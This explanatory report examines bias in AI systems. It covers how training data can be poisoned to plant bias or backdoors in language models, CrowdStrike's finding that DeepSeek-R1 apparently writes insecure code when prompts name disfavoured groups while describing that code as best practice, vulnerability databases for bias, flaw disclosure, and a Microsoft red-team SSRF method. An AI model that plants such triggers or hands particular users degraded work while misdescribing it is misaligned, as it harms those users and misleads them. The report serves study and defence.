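Chan and Tong assume that the attacker has access to the training data but don't explain how. Such access would be hard to get for a bank's internal records. It is easier for language models, whose developers collect much of their text from the web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that third parties can get poisoned text into web-scale training data in practical quantities. Models for languages with little online text may be especially exposed, since an attacker can more easily produce a large share of the online text in those languages.

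Attackers may also poison the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt an existing model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) poisoned 1% of such a dataset and produced a medical chatbot with a 23-point gap in response rates between patients from a targeted racial group and other patients.

Another route is synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, show that such text can pass on a chosen prejudice even when no example mentions the group. They asked models questions that the provided text did not answer, such as who probably committed a crime, and measured how far the models favoured the stereotype over "unknown". At the peak during training, average bias scores rose by 16 to 25 points in three model families, on a scale that runs to 100. They report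 almost no change on standard tests of reasoning and coding. The effect was weaker when the text came from a different model family, and training on mathematics problems did not produce it.

The attacker can also be the model's builder. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, study builders who train a model to give slanted answers about a chosen topic and then share it online. This bias is closer to political bias than to a disparity between groups, and the victims are the people who download the model. Both defences the researchers tested could remove the slant, but one made the model noticeably less capable and the other needed a lot of computing power.

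*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours online because exchanges with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. But Tay did not decide who got a loan or a job. Chan and Tong, Solans and colleagues, and Mehrabi and colleagues all illustrate their attacks with hypothetical cases, and none cites a real organisation whose decisions became discriminatory because of poisoned data. The threat is therefore plausible but undocumented, and unintentional bias is the more likely explanation for most disparities an auditor will meet. A real case would also be hard to recognise.

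### Poisoned or merely skewed?

A lender's file might record that, of 1,000 past borrowers from group B, 600 repaid and 400 defaulted. Those labels could be accurate if the lender collected the data during a recession that hit group B's neighbourhoods hardest. It is also possible that 700 borrowers repaid and an insider relabelled 100 of them as defaulters. If the file is identical in both cases, a given training procedure will produce the same model with the same disparities, so no calculation on the file or the model can reveal whether an insider changed the labels.

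Konstantinov and Lampert turn this idea into a proof. They construct two populations that need different models and show that an attacker can make the corrupted data from both look the same, so no learning method can determine which population the data came from, even with a larger sample. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) uses a similar model of corruption to describe both a deliberate adversary and unknown natural problems in the data. Solans and colleagues likewise note that people who label photos might, without malice, systematically mislabel photos of people with a certain skin colour.

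When Cho and colleagues tried to instil common stereotypes in language models, the share of biased answers rose by 26 to 62 percentage points. With the opposite of those stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent, the share changed by only 2 to 5 points. They argue that the attack does inject bias, since it affected the targeted group far more than others and even the reversed stereotypes had some effect. But the attack works best where it strengthens a prejudice the model already has, so its result will tend to look like ordinary bias.

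Inspecting individual records doesn't reliably separate poisoned examples from genuine minority ones either. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that help minorities by finding training examples that are hard for a model to learn and giving them more weight. In tests on photos of birds and faces, these methods picked out 93% to 97% of the examples from the rarest group, but also 98% to 100% of the poisoned ones. In one case, the extra weight raised an attack's success rate from zero to over 97%. Defences against poisoning also removed genuine minority examples as suspicious. In one experiment, accuracy for the worst-served group was 55% when the researchers kept those examples and 41% when the defence removed them. A security team that cleans its data this way to prevent unfair outcomes could therefore cause them.

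An investigator needs evidence from outside the file to tell the two histories apart. Provenance records show where each training example came from, who changed it and when. In the invented case, an edit log might show one account changing 100 labels in an afternoon, and the bank's payment ledger would show whether those borrowers had repaid. Konstantinov and Lampert stress strict data collection, Cho and colleagues call for better provenance, and official advice on data security is similar.

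Provenance also has limits. A log records that someone changed the labels but not why, so a clerk's misreading of the instructions could look the same as sabotage. If a survey never reached group B, perfect records would confirm that the data are authentic, but the data would still leave out group B. A log still narrows the inquiry from a whole dataset to particular edits and people, which a disparity figure cannot do.

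### Defences that do not depend on intent

A defender can sometimes limit the damage without deciding whether anyone meant harm. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, consider banks that train a model together without sharing their customers' records. Each bank trains on its own data and sends its results to a central server, which combines them. Defences that look for unusually inaccurate contributions miss a participant who keeps accuracy normal and maximises disparity. Fairis instead gives each participant a weight that falls as its disparity rises:

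weight before scaling = η − disparity, where η is a number slightly above 1

Disparity is the gap in true positive rates. With η at 1.01 and three banks whose disparities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the third bank's influence falls from a third to about a tenth. An honest bank with badly skewed data would lose as much influence as an attacker. No bank's weight reaches zero. In tests on Taiwanese credit data, Fairis cut a stealthy attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a rule that ignored the size of each participant's dataset.

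The method assumes that every participant reports its disparity honestly, which someone poisoning the model is unlikely to do. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the method does not contain the attack when the honest participants are already unfair, because the attacker no longer stands out.

For language models, Cho and colleagues tested a statistical screen that checks whether a dataset fits a suspected prejudice unusually well. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones, but it caught only one of the six with a gender bias. The defender also has to know which prejudice to look for.

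Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, defend models that summarise documents against poisoned training data, including poison that skews how summaries describe demographic groups. When they have the training data, they look for examples with unusually strong influence on the model, check those for suspicious content, and reverse the effect of those they flag without retraining from scratch. Between 85% and 92% of the flagged examples were poisoned. The rest were genuine, and the results of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give defenders reason to check which groups those came from.

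Sometimes the defender receives only a finished model, without its training data or provenance. To detect poisoning in this case, Thota and Nilizadeh make small changes to a document that preserve its meaning, then measure how much the model's summary changes. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones, and the test separated the two almost perfectly. Distinguishing a poisoned model from one trained on data that was skewed but not tampered with is a different and probably harder task.

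## DeepSeek-R1: political bias and insecure code

Anyone can download and run the language model DeepSeek-R1, but outsiders have not seen the data that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on. They can study how the model behaves but can only guess why. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike, found that R1 wrote less secure programs when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

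This section is about political bias, which usually appears in what a chatbot writes about politics. Here it may appear as a security flaw in a program, such as an administrator's page that anyone can open. Such a flaw is a vulnerability even under the CVE programme's strict definition. If the finding is right, political bias can directly cause software vulnerabilities.

### The experiment

Developers give a language model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before users make requests. CrowdStrike's basic system prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a few words about the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the programming.

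They wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, including databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 wordings, one of which added nothing. Because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next, they sent every combination five times:

50 tasks × 121 wordings × 5 repeats = 30,250 prompts per model

That gives 250 answers for each wording. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the behaviour it recorded came from the model itself.

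A second language model acted as judge and scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that really are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable programs that get flagged:

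F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy alone can make a judge seem better than it is. If four in five programs were safe, a judge that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate but have a recall of zero.

### What CrowdStrike found

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms (8.2/19), though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%, and The Hacker News and other outlets repeated that figure. Out of 250 programs, about 68 were vulnerable instead of 48, so most of the vulnerable programs for the Tibetan customer would probably have been vulnerable anyway.

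One task was to write PHP code that handles payment notifications from PayPal. R1's code was secure until the researchers added to the prompt that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet. R1 then wrote secret values into the program, where anyone who saw the code could read them, and the program was not valid PHP. The accompanying text still described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

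In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete app for a Uyghur community. R1 produced sign-up forms and an administrator's page, but no working check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. The app had severe vulnerabilities in every repetition, and in 35% of them it stored passwords with weak protection or none. Apps for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

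R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1's visible reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program before R1 declined to help in its final answer. A customer can see a refusal and go to another model, but may never find out that an app is missing a login check.

### Why it looks like a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model, often through data poisoning, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. R1 partly fits this description because it writes fairly good code in ordinary tests but worse code when the prompt contains a few irrelevant words, so a buyer who tested it without those words would have no warning. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, compares such models to "sleeper agents", which behave normally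 until a trigger appears.

A saboteur would probably want more dependable flaws, though. Nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system were not rated vulnerable. The flaws also varied, so an attacker would not know which one to look for. A control system in Tibet probably belongs to a Chinese state company, which would be a strange target for Chinese sabotage. The flaws could still be intentional, since an unreliable backdoor is easier to deny.

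CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that the training DeepSeek added to comply unintentionally caused emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Training on political answers may have taught R1 to associate names such as Falun Gong with something bad, and this association may then have affected its code.

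CrowdStrike offers this only as a possibility and says it lacks the information to establish the cause. R1's political lean is easier to accept, since NIST found that DeepSeek's models echoed far more misleading Communist Party narratives than American models did. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes a September 2025 Washington Post report, lists other explanations for the insecure code from CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers and other experts. The model might be withholding help under government direction, or its training data might include poorer code from places such as Tibet. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, placed the finding among the threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" from Chinese models, which goes well beyond what CrowdStrike claimed.

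### How strong is the evidence?

CrowdStrike sells security products, published the study on its own site and released only a few of its results. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked the most dramatic ones, since it gives no separate figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. CrowdStrike also does not report how much the political wordings affected the security of Western models' code, so it is hard to tell whether the problem is specific to R1.

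Testing many wordings also makes it more likely that some will differ from the baseline by chance. If the added words made no difference, a gap of at least 8.2 points between two sets of 250 answers would arise about 3% of the time, on a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent. That would be fairly good evidence for a single wording chosen in advance, but among 120 wordings, three or four would be expected to show a gap that large by chance. CrowdStrike says that several wordings produced statistically significant differences, but it does not say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

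Chance would not explain why the significant results clustered around politically sensitive names. CrowdStrike could probably settle the matter with data it already has. Its list of wordings suggests that each political phrase appeared in 12 of them, which would give 3,000 answers for Tibet in total. An 8-point gap across that many answers would be very hard to attribute to chance.

The Washington Post figures raise a further doubt about the Tibet example:

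| Customer | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

The middle two figures appeared two months apart and may come from different runs. If they are comparable, nearly half of the reported increase came from mentioning a control system, which is not a political topic. Mentioning Tibet added 4.4 points, or 11 programs in 250, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Other features of a prompt can also affect the security of the code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities when non-malicious prompts were less clear, complete or consistent.

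The Islamic State figure is much too high to explain so easily by chance, but it is poor evidence of specifically Chinese bias, because almost all governments condemn the group and Western models refuse to help it at all. R1 refused 61% of those requests, so the figure probably rests on only about a hundred programs. The requests it answered may also have involved different tasks from those it refused, which would make the comparison with the baseline less fair.

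If the judge's error rates were the same for every customer, its mistakes would make a real gap look smaller. For example, a judge that caught 90% of vulnerable programs and wrongly flagged 8% of safe ones would measure a true gap of 10 points as 8.2. A more serious concern is that the judge, itself a language model, might have flagged code more readily when it mentioned Tibet. A person scoring 85 answers drawn from all the wordings would have been unlikely to detect that.

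An independent attempt to replicate the result failed, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried two of the political wordings and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. They found no noticeable difference, whether they assessed the code with a judge like CrowdStrike's or with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. A further test on 282 samples, using a program to scan the code for known flaws, also found no difference.

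The failure is evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against one of 8 points, which comparing 100 answers with 100 would usually miss. One of the researchers' judges also rated about 85% of the programs as vulnerable even without political wording, which left little room for an increase. The researchers noted that they had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design. DeepSeek had not responded to the Washington Post's questions when Tom's Hardware covered the findings in *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

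### Tests of newer models

R1 dates from January 2025. In its 2026 study *What's in America's Code?*, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and the American model Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US federal agency. The increases were 130%, 20% and 5%. Luria attributes the largest to Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, so any increase for V4-Pro was at most 20%. Claude showed no increase.

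Booz Allen's result does not simply confirm the earlier one. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 had written its most secure code for American customers. Booz Allen included Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong customers in its tests but published no figures on the security of the code they received. It did record V4-Pro declining a request because Falun Gong is banned in China. Refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score. These were spread across five models, eight tasks and 27 wordings, so each combination had less than one scored run on average. Booz Allen states that the models did not generate backdoors.

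Luria's study, published in October 2026, has a better measure of security because it does not depend on a judge's opinion. Hirundo, the company behind the study, had Qwen3-Coder build a web service for storing private secrets, changed only the customer, and attacked each finished app with ready-made exploits. An app counted as hackable only if an attack worked. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the percentages. Hirundo also modified the model to remove its pro-Party answers, reportedly without coding tasks, and repeated the test.

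| Problem and customers compared | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Leaks users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable despite a request for secure code: US contractor / neutral | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

In the typical leak, the app checked that a user had logged in but not that the secret belonged to that user, so any account holder could read everyone else's secrets.

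If poor code from particular regions were the cause, removing political attitudes should have made little difference, so the modified model's results favour an explanation like CrowdStrike's, but they are not conclusive. With 190 apps per contractor, the first gap could have narrowed from 11 points to 1 by chance, although the change for the Hong Kong group is harder to explain that way. The modified model also wrote safer code for neutral customers, so the procedure may have changed more than its politics. Hirundo sells this kind of modification and so has an interest in the result. Antipov mentions an independent check that cast doubt on the findings, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no outside replication, and no response from the Qwen team, by 1 November.

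*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) also looked for differences linked to the user's demographic group, and found no systematic pattern in security flaws for GPT-OSS-120B or Gemini 2.5. The number of flaws in GPT-OSS-120B's code ranged from 34 to 71 depending on the user described, against 48 for a neutral prompt. But the study relied on an automatic scanner, and these can miss many flaws. When Hirundo ran a scanner on 1,840 of its apps, the scanner flagged two, although attacks had succeeded against 1,144.

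### Who is harmed?

The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, presents the named groups as the victims. An organisation such as a Uyghur association would suffer if its app exposed its members, but the members would suffer more. They might have joined under their real names without knowing which model wrote the software. People with no political role, such as customers of a bank in Tibet, could also be affected, and for them this is an unfair outcome in the same sense as a refused loan.

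The developer may be a contractor with no connection to the group that Beijing dislikes. If a company describes such a customer in its coding assistant's system prompt, every program the assistant writes afterwards would carry the extra risk. The contractor would have to repair any damage and might be liable for it. An outside attacker could look for holes in apps built for these groups without having tampered with the model. None of these studies links a real break-in to such code.

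Leaving irrelevant details about the customer out of the prompt takes no extra work. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks will not contain their wording. In Hirundo's test, asking for secure code did not close the gap. Even the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable 59% of the time, and Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, concludes that anyone using Qwen's code would need other checks. Checking that users can open only their own records would catch the most common type of leak, whether or not politics contributed to it.

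## Recording bias in AI vulnerability databases

When someone finds a missing login check, like those in the apps that R1 wrote, in a released product, the flaw can get a CVE number, and customers can look up whether their version has it. A company that downloads a language model to sort job applications can check the software that runs it for known flaws this way, but will have trouble finding out whether the model itself stereotypes women. In this section, "bias" means group bias of this kind.

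A useful vulnerability record needs more than an identifying number. Cattell and colleagues explain that a full entry in the National Vulnerability Database also identifies the product in a standard form, classifies the weakness and gives a severity score. The CVE programme began in 1999, but security specialists did not formally establish these additions until the mid-2000s. The nearest equivalent for bias is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit.

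### One entry tested against the CVE definition

AVID-2022-V001 concerns bert-base-uncased, a Google language model that fills in missing words in sentences such as "The woman worked as a ...". AVID (2022) reports significant gender bias in the model's completions, including negative social and professional stereotypes about women, and cites two tests. HONEST measures how often the model completes sentences about people with hurtful words, and WinoBias checks whether it links jobs to genders according to stereotype.

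A weakness in a product qualifies for a CVE number only if someone can exploit it to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An AI model is a product, and a tendency to stereotype is arguably a weakness, at least for a company that wants to use the model to sort job applications.

Exploitation is harder to establish, because the model produces stereotyped output for every user without any attack. If a recruiter used the model to rank CVs, an applicant who knew about the bias might change "women's chess club" to "chess club" to avoid a penalty. That would not be an attack on the recruiter, and the entry records no such tool or technique.

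The entry also does not meet the impact requirement. The bias leaks no data and stops nothing from running. Integrity is the closest fit because it requires outputs to stay correct, but "nurse" and "engineer" are both possible answers to the sentence about the woman. The bias appears only in the pattern across many sentences, and nobody made an unauthorised change to produce it. The looser CVE wording, which refers to violating an explicit or implicit security policy, would cover the bias only if such a policy addressed stereotypes.

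NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get CVE numbers. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, classes bias as a statistical behaviour of models that application developers should deal with in their designs. Before assigning a CVE number to a model, it would ask whether the model has failed in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it.

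NVIDIA is right about V001 on the first question. Its position on the second is more doubtful for bias, because products can differ as much as the face recognition algorithms in NIST's tests did, and a record for each would help buyers choose. Application developers also need to know about a bias before they can design around it.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

AVID uses the word "vulnerability" more loosely than the CVE system does. It defines a vulnerability as high-level evidence of an AI failure mode, "in line with the NIST CVEs", but its entry V001 would not qualify for a CVE number.

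According to AVID's *Taxonomy Library*, the database classifies failures by effect (security, ethics or performance) and by six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. V001 comes under ethics, as a failure of group fairness at the evaluation stage. AVID's entry for Microsoft's chatbot Tay has a security tag for the poisoning and ethics tags for group fairness and toxicity. This is sensible because one entry can record both an attack and its unfair result.

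Each vulnerability can have several reports attached, which document particular occurrences. AVID's *Base Classes* ranks four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. The invented lender from the start could have produced all four:

| Report type | AVID's requirement | Example from the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Qualitative evaluation of one or a few samples | Two applications, identical except for the first name, with different results |
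| Advisory | Qualitative evaluation of several incidents | A review of a dozen similar complaints |
| Measurement | Data and a metric | An equalized odds difference of 0.20 |
| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | The same 0.20, against a limit of 0.10 |

One working demonstration is usually enough to establish an ordinary software vulnerability. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) ranks a single example as the lowest level of evidence, which suits bias much better. Both reports behind its entry V001 are classed as detections.

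The entry is less helpful to someone who has to act on it. It names Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as the deployer, but it leaves the developer field blank and offers no fix. The cross-references are also unreliable. The entry lists its reports as R0001 and R0003, whereas AVID's documentation and the OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* page list R0001 and R0002. Even so, other developers have adopted the classification. According to Giskard's *AVID* page, the company's model scanner includes AVID categories in its reports by default.

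In 2026, AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, agents and the tools for building them, as Majumdar announces in *What's New in AVID*. The new release added 277 reports, drawn largely from published CVEs and red-team tests of language models. A model that only scores loans or ranks job applicants would now fall outside the database, even though such models can do some of the most direct harm to disadvantaged groups.

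AVID has also stopped adding vulnerabilities and accepts only reports. Majumdar explains that this is because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. V001 remains as a legacy entry. Someone who found the same bias in a current chatbot could still file a report, but AVID would not call it a vulnerability.

Another catalogue, the AI Incident Database, collects accounts of harm. Its incident 12 is a study in which researchers from Boston University and Microsoft demonstrated gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. The database now defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, and an issue as an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. V001 looks more like an issue, since it documents what a model tends to do and doesn't identify anyone the model has harmed.

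### How severe is a bias?

V001 has no severity score, and the usual method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), would not produce a useful one. CVSS rates weaknesses from 0 to 10 by how easily someone can attack them and how much an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. A weakness that affects none of these three properties gets a zero, so V001 would get a zero however many people used the model.

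Suspicion of an attacker can affect whether a model's bias is recorded as a vulnerability. *WS-2024-0005* (2024), an entry in the security company Mend.io's database, concerns a BERT model that flags toxic comments. The model misclassifies text with a specific linguistic pattern, which the entry attributes to a suspected malicious attacker. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and no fix. NVIDIA makes a similar exception, accepting that a model with a deliberately planted backdoor may warrant a CVE number.

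If the pattern were a dialect, the model would wrongly flag comments written in it whether a saboteur or a careless choice of training data was responsible, yet one case could score 8.7 and the other zero. As the work on poisoned data showed, it may be impossible to tell which case it is from the model alone. The distinction makes sense for a security team deciding whether to hunt for an intruder, but it is a poor measure of harm to the people whose comments are flagged.

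The size of a disparity isn't a good measure of severity either. If a small lender approves qualified applicants from group B 20 percentage points less often than those from group A, and 500 qualified people from group B apply each year, about 100 of them miss out on a loan because of the gap. A national lender with a gap of only 2 points and a million qualified applicants from group B a year would wrongly refuse 20,000. A severity score for bias would have to account for the gap, the number of people affected and what they lose. For a base model like bert-base-uncased, the last two depend on what other developers build with it, and the base model's bias score may be a poor guide to bias in the finished application.

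### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately and gives it time to respond before telling the public. Cattell and colleagues propose a parallel process for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. It covers anything they define as a flaw, whether or not it can be exploited, so V001 would count if the stated intent for the model had included completions free of gender stereotypes.

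The case for a separate process begins with statistics, since a single error rarely proves bias. Suppose a company promises that a fifth of its image generator's pictures of engineers will show women. A user makes 20 pictures, and two show women instead of the expected four. A generator that kept the promise would produce two or fewer about 20% of the time. The chance that it would produce 20 or fewer in 200 pictures is below one in a thousand.

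A sample of 200 pictures can look convincing even if the user picked them from 2,000 because they best supported the complaint. The company might be able to refute a selective report with its own records, but it could also dismiss an honest report by citing records that nobody else can see. Cattell and colleagues worry about accepting bad reports, which damages trust in a system that works, and about rejecting good ones, which leaves real problems in place.

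Intent is also harder to determine in AI systems than in conventional software. Cattell and colleagues point to Facebook's moderation rules, which are so complex that an outsider may not be able to tell whether a decision broke them or was an ordinary mistake. Two aims can also conflict. If one political group breaks the rules more often, a moderation model that enforces them equally will remove more of that group's posts, and so may break a promise to treat political groups equally.

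Cattell and colleagues propose extending model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and limits, to give everyone something to check against. The card would state the model's purpose, with precise measures where possible. One of their examples is an image generator meant to show people in particular careers at US demographic rates. The card would also list known problems that the vendor does not intend to fix, or cannot fix, within a year.

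A researcher would submit inputs, outputs and an argument that the outputs violate the card. The vendor would first check that the examples support the claim, then decide whether the behaviour falls outside the stated intent and within the scope for reports. If the vendor rejected the report, the researcher could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could request the vendor's data and examine it without showing it to the researcher, which would deal with the dispute over the image generator's records.

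Automated verification would rerun the submitted examples and add accepted ones to the vendor's tests. The tests would run periodically, because a problem fixed in one version can return in the next. This would help with online models, which vendors can change without users noticing, leaving researchers unable to reproduce the original result. But rerunning 200 selected prompts would show only that the outputs are real. The panel would still have to judge whether the prompts were a fair sample.

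### Can a developer define bias away?

Defining a flaw by the developer's stated intent gives developers a reason to promise very little. If the card for bert-base-uncased included a warning that the model repeats gender stereotypes, V001 would be a known limitation instead of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues accept a similar outcome for a model that Mistral released as a base for others to build on, noting that this purpose excludes many reportable flaws. They also call the model's card too sparse for their process.

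One proposal is a "common use" clause for general-purpose models. Once enough people use a model for some purpose, flaws in that use could be reported even if the developer never intended it. If many employers used a chatbot to screen applicants, for example, researchers could report bias in its screening. Reviews would take place every three or six months. In borderline cases, a review panel could recommend a change to the model card, or decide that a problem outside the scope was still harmful enough to publish.

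This only partly closes the gap. Cattell and colleagues do not set a threshold for common use, and at first each company would identify the common uses of its own model. A rare but serious use, such as advising one country's judges on sentencing, might never reach the threshold. A developer could also accept that hiring is a common use and still list bias as a problem it cannot fix. The panel's power to recommend publication is the stronger safeguard because it does not depend on the card.

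*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by dropping stated intent from the definition. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal for third-party flaw disclosure by several of the same researchers. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This resembles the looser CVE wording without the restriction to security. Developers could no longer keep a behaviour from counting as a flaw by writing a vague model card, but people would have to argue about which implicit policies exist. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour.

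### Where a bias report can go

FLARE-AI is also a working prototype of a reporting form. The researcher answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and the form sorts the report accordingly. If both answers were no, V001 would become a hazard report, which describes conditions that may lead to harm. The researcher can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether this leads to more reports or quicker fixes.

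They also compared 12 existing reporting systems. Five of them, including AVID and the AI Incident Database, accept hazards, but none of the four forms run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI does. Three of those forms accept vulnerabilities and the fourth accepts safety incidents. A researcher can therefore publicly record a bias like V001 fairly easily, but may struggle to report it to the company that could fix it.

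Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found a similar gap in the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The mismatch is large, although the 41% overstates the share of bias, since it includes 15 points for misinformation, and the incident data over-represents cases that attract news coverage. More than a third of the vendors had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability.

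There are exceptions. The travel company Skyscanner gives researchers an example query for "AI Bias Testing". Piao and colleagues found that some companies' 2024 policy updates set payments for problems such as bias. A few organisations have also run bias bounties, which reward people for finding unfair behaviour.

Vendors that exclude AI problems from their programmes mostly argue that the behaviour is expected, has no demonstrable impact or cannot be reproduced. OpenAI's policy describes model safety problems as unsuitable for bug bounties because they are not separate faults that a developer can fix directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for each biased answer, but vendors should still provide somewhere to report a well-documented pattern. Piao and colleagues recommend separate safety channels and enough data sharing for outside researchers to study the harm, without asking vendors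 to treat such problems as vulnerabilities.

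## Microsoft's red team: gender bias and a server flaw compared

Many AI vendors accept reports of security flaws but have no channel for reports of bias. Microsoft's AI red team, which tests the company's own products, looks for both and describes them in the same format. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains the format and illustrates it with five operations. In one, the team tested an image generator for gender bias, and in another it found a conventional security flaw in a video-processing application.

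The team officially began in 2018 and at first looked mainly for ordinary vulnerabilities and for inputs that fool machine learning models. It increasingly tested for harmful content as Microsoft built language models into its products. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bias here means group bias, except in some of the laboratory tests at the end.

### One format for two kinds of failure

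Each write-up names the system under test and the actor, the person the testers imitate. It then lists tactics, which are the stages of an attack, and techniques, which are the methods used at each stage. It also gives the steps to reproduce the result, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. The team starts with the impact, although it comes last on the form. They pick a harm that could plausibly happen and work backwards to the ways someone could cause it.

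The flaw in the video application was a server-side request forgery. A company's internal machines usually refuse connections from the internet but accept them from the company's own servers. If one of those servers fetches files for users, an outsider can give it an internal address, and the server will make the request that the outsider could not.

The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The testers uploaded a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist of the addresses where a program can find the pieces of a video. These can include internal addresses, so the testers checked the application's responses for details of internal resources. The flaw was unrelated to the application's AI model.

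| | Image generator | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | Text-to-image generator | Generative AI application that processes video |
| Actor | Average user | Adversarial user |
| Tactics and techniques | Access to the model through its normal interface | Scanning for services, exploiting one that faces the public, gaining extra privileges |
| Procedure | Write prompts that leave gender open, such as "a secretary" and "a boss" | Scan, build the playlist, send it, monitor the replies |
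| Weakness | Model bias | Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) |
| Impact | Content that may reinforce gender stereotypes | Unauthorised privileges |

The format suits the server flaw better. CWE-918 is an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, where an engineer can look up the problem's cause and how to prevent it. In the gender bias case, "model bias" only restates the finding. An average user typing a prompt is also an odd fit for a list of attack tactics.

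Still, the format can describe an unintended failure, unlike NIST's headings for attacks on AI. But it has no separate entry for the people harmed. The "average user" may be a designer who is happy with the picture of a male boss, while the people it stereotypes see it later in a recruitment brochure.

### What counts as proof

One reply containing details of an internal machine is enough to prove that the server flaw exists, but one picture of a male boss is not enough to prove gender bias, so the testers sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the pictures, from a prompt about a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, but give no counts by gender.

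Suppose that 40 of the 50 pictures showed the boss as a man. The observed share, p, is 0.8, but another 50 pictures would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method that captures the true share in about 95% of samples. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

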